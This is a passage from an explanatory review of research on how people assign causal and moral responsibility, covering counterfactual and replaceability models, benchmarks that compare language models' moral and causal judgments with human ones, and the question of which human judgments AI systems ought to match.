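Wu and colleagues connect this to victim blaming. Earlier research found that people blame someone more for a bad outcome that the person could have foreseen or prevented, and that they often blame victims because they imagine the victim, rather than the perpetrator, acting differently. To predict Blue's responsibility, the model simulates what would have happened without Blue, whereas for Red's it keeps Blue in the scene and gives Red the beliefs that a rational agent would have formed after the first round. The model assigns Red more responsibility the more likely Red would have been to reach the star with those beliefs. Its predictions correlated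 with judgments of Red's responsibility at 0.79, compared with 0.98 for the combined model's predictions of Blue's responsibility.

This plausibly explains one way that victim blaming could arise. But failing to reach a star is very different from being the victim of a crime, and the experiment leaves out other likely influences, such as a wish to believe that people get what they deserve. The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. When Langenhoff and colleagues asked about committee votes, ratings of responsibility depended mostly on how important the vote was, while ratings of moral wrongness depended mostly on how surprising it was. Participants may have meant that Red could have avoided the failure, not that Red had done anything wrong.

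The drop in Blue's responsibility is harder to explain. An observer who uses Bayes' rule should be more certain that Blue is a hinderer after watching it hinder Red twice. But participants who saw both rounds were more divided about Blue's intention, a result Wu and colleagues call surprising. Those who thought Blue more helpful also held it less responsible, as the theory predicts, but the theory doesn't predict their doubts about Blue's intention.

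### Which alternative do people imagine?

Removing Blue and correcting Red's beliefs are two of many possible changes to the scene. An observer could also imagine Blue standing still, or someone else in Blue's place. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how people choose between such alternatives, and the choice can matter a great deal.

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, studied judgments in which people seem to imagine a replacement. In their fictional village, building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. If the carpenter who helped had been unavailable, the villagers would have asked the other carpenters one by one. The probability of finding a replacement is:

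Replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the probability that a particular replacement would have agreed. With three other carpenters who would each agree with probability 0.75, replaceability is 1 − 0.25³, or 0.98. If they are busy and would each agree with probability 0.25, it is 0.58. The model predicts less responsibility for people who are easier to replace, even when everyone's actual contribution was equally necessary.

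In the first experiment, 50 people judged ships whose builders each had zero to three possible replacements. The model's predictions correlated with average judgments at 0.99. This isn't a very demanding test, because any theory in which each extra replacement matters a little less would make similar predictions. A second experiment also varied how busy the replacements were. Builders with four readily available replacements got an average responsibility of 63.3, compared with 69.5 for those whose four replacements were all busy. The difference is small, but it is evidence that people consider how available replacements are as well as how many there are.

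People differed here too. In the first experiment, the replacement model best explained the judgments of 32 people, while the other 18 came closer to giving every builder equal responsibility. Another 50 people judged gears in a machine instead of builders and showed much the same pattern. Replaceability therefore seems to affect how people judge causes in general, not only how they judge someone's character.

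Wu and Gerstenberg suggest that people imagine a different action when they judge an action, and a different person when they judge the person as a whole. Courts make similar comparisons when they ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action, and what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's position. The suggestion is sensible, but their experiments don't test it. Without a rule for picking the alternative in advance, researchers have some freedom to choose whichever one fits the ratings.

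A small change to the grid world would help to test such a rule. Suppose Red can reach the star only if someone moves a box. Blue moves it, but another helper would have done so with probability 0.98 if Blue hadn't. With an intention rating of 90, the equation from Experiment 1 predicts a responsibility rating of about 90 if people imagine the scene with neither helper, because Blue then made all the difference. It predicts about 65 if they imagine the other helper stepping in, because Blue then made almost no difference.

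## Human moral judgment as a standard for AI

Gerstenberg's models predict how people judge, which leaves open whether an AI system should judge the same way. He has answered that question only conditionally. In Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), an interview about his research, he says that if we want AI to emulate human thinking in important ways, it will probably need mental models that let it work out, step by step, how events could have gone differently.

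His main reason is that an AI's explanations won't make sense to people if it uses the word "cause" differently than they do. When an AI says that A caused B, people take this to mean that B wouldn't have happened without A. Suppose an AI tells a hospital's technicians that a software update caused a server to crash, when it has only established that the crash came right after the update. The technicians will conclude that the server would have kept running without the update, and remove it. If a failing disk would have brought the server down anyway, removing the update won't fix the problem.

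The AI also has to pick out the causes that people find relevant, a problem known as causal selection. Gerstenberg points out that the Big Bang is in principle a cause of everything, but people don't want it as an explanation. When an AI system contributes to harm, the choice of cause can have legal consequences. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that such harm usually results from a mixture of human behavior, system failure and poor oversight, and that a court has to select among these causes.

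These are reasons for an AI to know how people will understand it, but they don't require it to share people's views about who deserves blame. Gerstenberg also sees dangers in the ability he describes. A prosecutor could show a jury a realistic simulation in which a defendant drives more slowly and nobody gets hurt, although either side could have produced 100 simulations with different endings. He suggests that experts run many simulations and tell the court how uncertain the answer is, for example by saying there is a 98% chance that the car's speed contributed.

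Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), including Gerstenberg, give a more directly moral reason in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. They argue that language models need sound moral reasoning because they increasingly take part in decisions that affect people's lives. Sound reasoning isn't necessarily humanlike, and they leave open which values models should learn, but the lab's experiments compare models' answers with people's.

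### Agreement on 206 stories

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, collected 206 short stories from 24 cognitive science papers. In 144 of them, the question is whether someone or something caused an outcome, and in the other 62, it is whether an action was morally permissible. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. It took both children to break the horse, but people tend to say that Billy caused it to break.

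Two experts labeled each story with the factors that the original researchers had studied. The causal factors were:

- whether the outcome needed several causes together or only one
- whether the agent knew the relevant facts
- whether the norm in the story was a rule or just what usually happens
- whether the event was abnormal
- whether the agent acted or failed to act
- when the event happened relative to the others

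The moral factors were whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, whether the agent used personal force, whether the agent intervened on the source of the danger or on its victims, and whether the agent also stood to benefit.

For each story, 25 people answered yes or no. The researchers counted a story as a "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, as a "no" if fewer than 40% did, and as ambiguous otherwise. They sorted each model's answers into the same three classes and defined agreement as the percentage of stories where the model's class matched the human one.

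OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with 43.1% agreement on the causal stories and 41.9% on the moral ones. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, had 34.0% and 26.6%. Even GPT-4's moral score is low, because people were split on 29 of the 62 moral stories and a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have reached 47%. The measure is harsh because a model gets no credit for a firm answer to a question that narrowly divides people. On the clear-cut moral stories alone, GPT-4 scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

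Newer models generally agreed with people more, but not always. The later of two GPT-3.5 versions, which had additional training on human feedback, agreed more than the earlier one on causal stories (41.3% versus 37.8%) but less on moral ones (20.2% versus 32.3%). Prompt wording also mattered. Putting "James is a consequentialist" before the moral stories raised the earlier version's agreement by about eight points.

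To explain the totals, Nie and colleagues calculated how much each factor changed the answers. They took the average rate of "yes" answers across stories with a given feature and subtracted the average across stories with the opposite feature. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to judge an event to be the cause if it was abnormal than if it was normal. The difference was even larger for the later version of GPT-3.5. People were also more likely to select events that broke a rule than events that were merely unusual, while ChatGPT and that version of GPT-3.5 showed the opposite tendency.

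The models' judgments of the moral stories also matched people's only in part. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 were, like people, less likely to permit harm by personal force, and no model was clearly more likely to permit harm as a side effect than harm as a means. People were more likely to accept a harmful action when it also saved the agent, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more likely to accept one when it benefited only others.

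This is good evidence that similar totals can hide different patterns of judgment, but weaker evidence about which factor is responsible, because the stories came from different papers and nobody balanced the factors across them. If most stories with personal force also involved avoidable harm, for example, a simple difference in averages would mix the two effects.

### Dilemmas built from causal graphs

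Fränken and colleagues dealt with this problem by writing every combination of three factors. Their benchmark, *OffTheRails*, starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. It varies whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable, and whether the agent acts or fails to prevent someone else from acting. This gives eight versions of each of the 50 scenarios, or 400 items.

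In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which would temporarily deprive residents of it. In the avoidable version, the park stays open unless Noor goes ahead. In the inevitable version, city-mandated construction will close it anyway. In the omission version, a colleague will renovate the park and Noor doesn't intervene.

GPT-4 filled in the details of the scenarios. When asked to write both causal structures at once, it couldn't reliably tell a means from a side effect, so the researchers had it write them separately and supervised that stage.

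The researchers tested only ten scenarios, or 80 items, all with mild harms and mild benefits. A hundred people each rated 16 items for how permissible the action was and whether the agent intended the harm. Participants found harm less permissible, and more likely to be intended, when it was a means and when it was avoidable. Avoidability affected permissibility more than twice as much as whether the harm was a means (0.24, compared with 0.09). The researchers report no credible effect of acting rather than failing to act. However, the interval around their estimate for permissibility excludes zero, and participants rated actions slightly more permissible than omissions, the opposite of what the researchers predicted.

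GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the same two effects and likewise no clear difference between acts and omissions. Their permissibility ratings correlated with people's. The correlations were lower for their intention ratings, which were often neutral or the lowest possible.

So on these items the models did respond to means and side effects, unlike the models in *MoCa*, possibly because the generated stories state the causal structure in nearly identical phrases, such as "as a means to", which a model could respond to without working out the structure. GPT-4 had also written the stories it judged. Fränken and colleagues suggest that the effects on people were weak because readers may have assumed that someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't, much as people imagine replacements for the villagers who build ships.

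### The same answer for different reasons

Later studies looked more closely at how models arrive at their answers. In the 2025 paper *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a task that researchers had already used with people. Two contestants try to lift a box together. Each has a strength, the most force they can exert, and an effort, the share of that strength they use. They succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

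Suppose the box weighs 7. Ann has a strength of 10 and uses 30% of it, while Ben has a strength of 5 and uses 60%. Each exerts a force of 3, so their combined force of 6 is too little to lift the box. Ann and Ben deserve equal blame if blame depends on force, but Ann deserves more if it depends on effort. Under a counterfactual rule, Ann also deserves more blame, because the pair would have lifted the box about 87% of the time if she had picked a higher level of effort at random, compared with about half the time if Ben had done so.

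People's judgments best fit a combination of effort and these counterfactuals, with correlations of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. The models' answers looked different:

| Model | Match with people, failures | Match with people, successes | Match with force rule, failures | Match with force rule, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
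| GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

For failures, force describes the models' answers much better than human judgments do. For successes, the models' answers correlate more with people's than with the force rule, so those correlations alone don't show that the models rely on force. The matched pairs are stronger evidence that they do. When two contestants exerted the same force, the models gave them similar credit or blame, even if one had hardly tried. When both tried equally hard and failed, people blamed them about equally, but the models blamed the weaker one more.

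In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues extended the blame and credit test to ten models from three companies. Larger models generally agreed more with people about failures, but force still best explained most models' answers. It isn't clear why; the models may be poor at this kind of counterfactual reasoning, or they may be capable of it but not treat it as relevant to blame.

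Wu and Dreher (2026), working outside the lab, found a similar gap with newer models in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. They used a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They compared five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, with published data from two human samples of 125 and 742 people. For the smaller sample, the models' average ratings of the physician's character correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95, although each correlation uses only four averages.

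The models differed from people in the motives they attributed to the physician. People thought a physician who reported the fraud was no more motivated to help others than one who stayed silent (a difference of −0.01 on a six-point scale), but every model rated the one who reported it higher, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also saw more hostility in reporting (0.66 points), while the models' hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently. In four of the five models, hostile motives were also less closely tied to judgments of character than in people.

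Many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, so that last comparison is less certain. This ceiling effect can't explain why reporting raised the models' ratings of helpfulness but left people's unchanged. The newest of these models came out in 2025, so current ones may do better, but a high correlation in moral ratings would not be enough to show that they do.

### Blaming a driver and an AI

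People also have to judge AI systems themselves. *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) studies how people divide responsibility when a person and an AI share the driving. The car has to cross an eight-by-eight grid to reach the person's workplace on time. The person knows about road closures but not which traffic spots are congested, while the AI knows which spots are congested but not about the closures. Neither knows about accidents in advance. At some point, the AI asks whether to switch drivers, and the person decides who will drive the rest of the way.

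The model for the person's responsibility, R, uses two quantities:

R = α₁ + α₂E + α₃S + α₄(E × S)

E is how strongly one would have expected the other decision, given what the person knew at the time. S is the probability that the car would have arrived on time after that decision. The α's are weights fitted to participants' ratings, and the last term lets the effect of S depend on E. For the AI, the model estimates whether the car would have arrived on time with no AI at all, and adds a term that rises as the person's responsibility falls.

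Fifty people watched 16 failed trips and rated both drivers' responsibility from 0 to 100. In each pair of trips, the car took the same path, but a traffic spot on the route not taken was congested in one trip and clear in the other, so a different decision would have prevented only one of the failures. Participants held the person about 6.5 points more responsible when a different decision would have prevented the failure. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.75 to 13.78.

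Across the trips, the counterfactual model's predictions correlated with average judgments of the person at 0.83, compared with 0.38 for how long the person drove. For judgments of the AI, driving time was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.64 for the counterfactual model. Participants also held the person more responsible than the AI overall, and a bad decision about switching raised the person's rating but not the AI's.

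The difference between judgments about the person and the AI may come from their roles, since only the person ever decided whether to switch. It may also be that people judge humans by what they could have done and machines by what they did. An experiment in which the AI sometimes decides and the person only assists would separate the two explanations. Participants differed from one another here too. Time at the wheel best explained judgments about the person for 21 of the 50 participants, and the full model did for only three.

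### Which judgments should an AI match?

All of these studies measure people's judgments, which can be wrong. In the grid world study, participants blamed Red more once they knew that Blue had hindered it before. A model that copied these judgments would also copy a tendency toward victim blaming.

There is also no single human standard for AI to copy. Kupfer et al. report that judgments of whether an act was wrong depend mainly on what the person intended and believed, while blame and punishment depend more on the outcome. They also describe a study in which people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave mental states more weight than people in eight small-scale societies did. The weight also varied between scenarios within every society, so cultures can't simply be sorted by whether they care about intentions. Newer studies that gave equally clear information about intent found no difference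 in how much intentions matter for harm and for violations of food and sex taboos, although earlier research suggested that they matter less for taboo violations.

Some of this variation may be reasonable, since a society may have good grounds for punishing dangerous carelessness whatever the person meant. Other variation is harder to defend. Strong partisans in the United States gave the same excuse, such as that a violation was accidental, less weight when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. Averaging many people's judgments would not necessarily remove a bias that many of them share.

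People's judgments can also differ from their behavior. Nie and colleagues mention research on self-driving cars in which people wanted others to be more altruistic than they tended to be themselves. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) therefore asks language models three separate questions about a person deciding whether to report someone close to them: what is right, what people would do, and what the model itself would decide. An AI could match people on one of these but not the others.

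Some philosophers have nonetheless wanted AI's moral judgments to closely match those of humans. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an argument from 2000 that a morally competent AI should make judgments indistinguishable from a human's. It also cites a study in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly better than that of a representative American sample and of an expert ethicist. If people sometimes prefer a model's moral reasoning to a human's, they may not want AI to imitate human judgment exactly.

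The best defense of the lab's comparisons is that they don't require models to imitate people. A factor-by-factor analysis shows where a model's judgments differ from people's, and researchers can then ask whether each difference is a mistake. Nie and colleagues come close to saying this. They use "agreement" instead of "accuracy" to avoid implying that more agreement is necessarily better, and they suggest that we may want models to favor benefits to others more than people do. Xiang and colleagues are similarly careful, saying that judging by force could be a problem if people expect models to reason about teamwork as humans do.

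The defense works, but it doesn't settle the moral question. Sometimes there is a good argument for the human judgment. Effort shows how much someone wants to contribute, and Xiang and colleagues note that people willing to make an effort are more likely to improve. A manager who used a model to award bonuses based on force alone would therefore ignore useful information. In other cases the model's answer may be better. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap (2026)* reports that language models largely agree with people about how responsible patients are for habits such as smoking or drinking. But models without step-by-step reasoning were more reluctant than people to hold patients responsible for the resulting illness or for losing access to care. Doctors and ethicists could reasonably side with the models on that.

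Experiments can sometimes help decide whether AI should follow the human example. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which Gerstenberg co-wrote, compared language models with people as helpers on code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. The models stepped in earlier and more often, and tended to give complete solutions where people gave hints. The researchers also measured how the models' help affected success on new problems, so they didn't have to assume that the human way was better. No comparable measurement could establish whether a smoker deserves to lose access to care.
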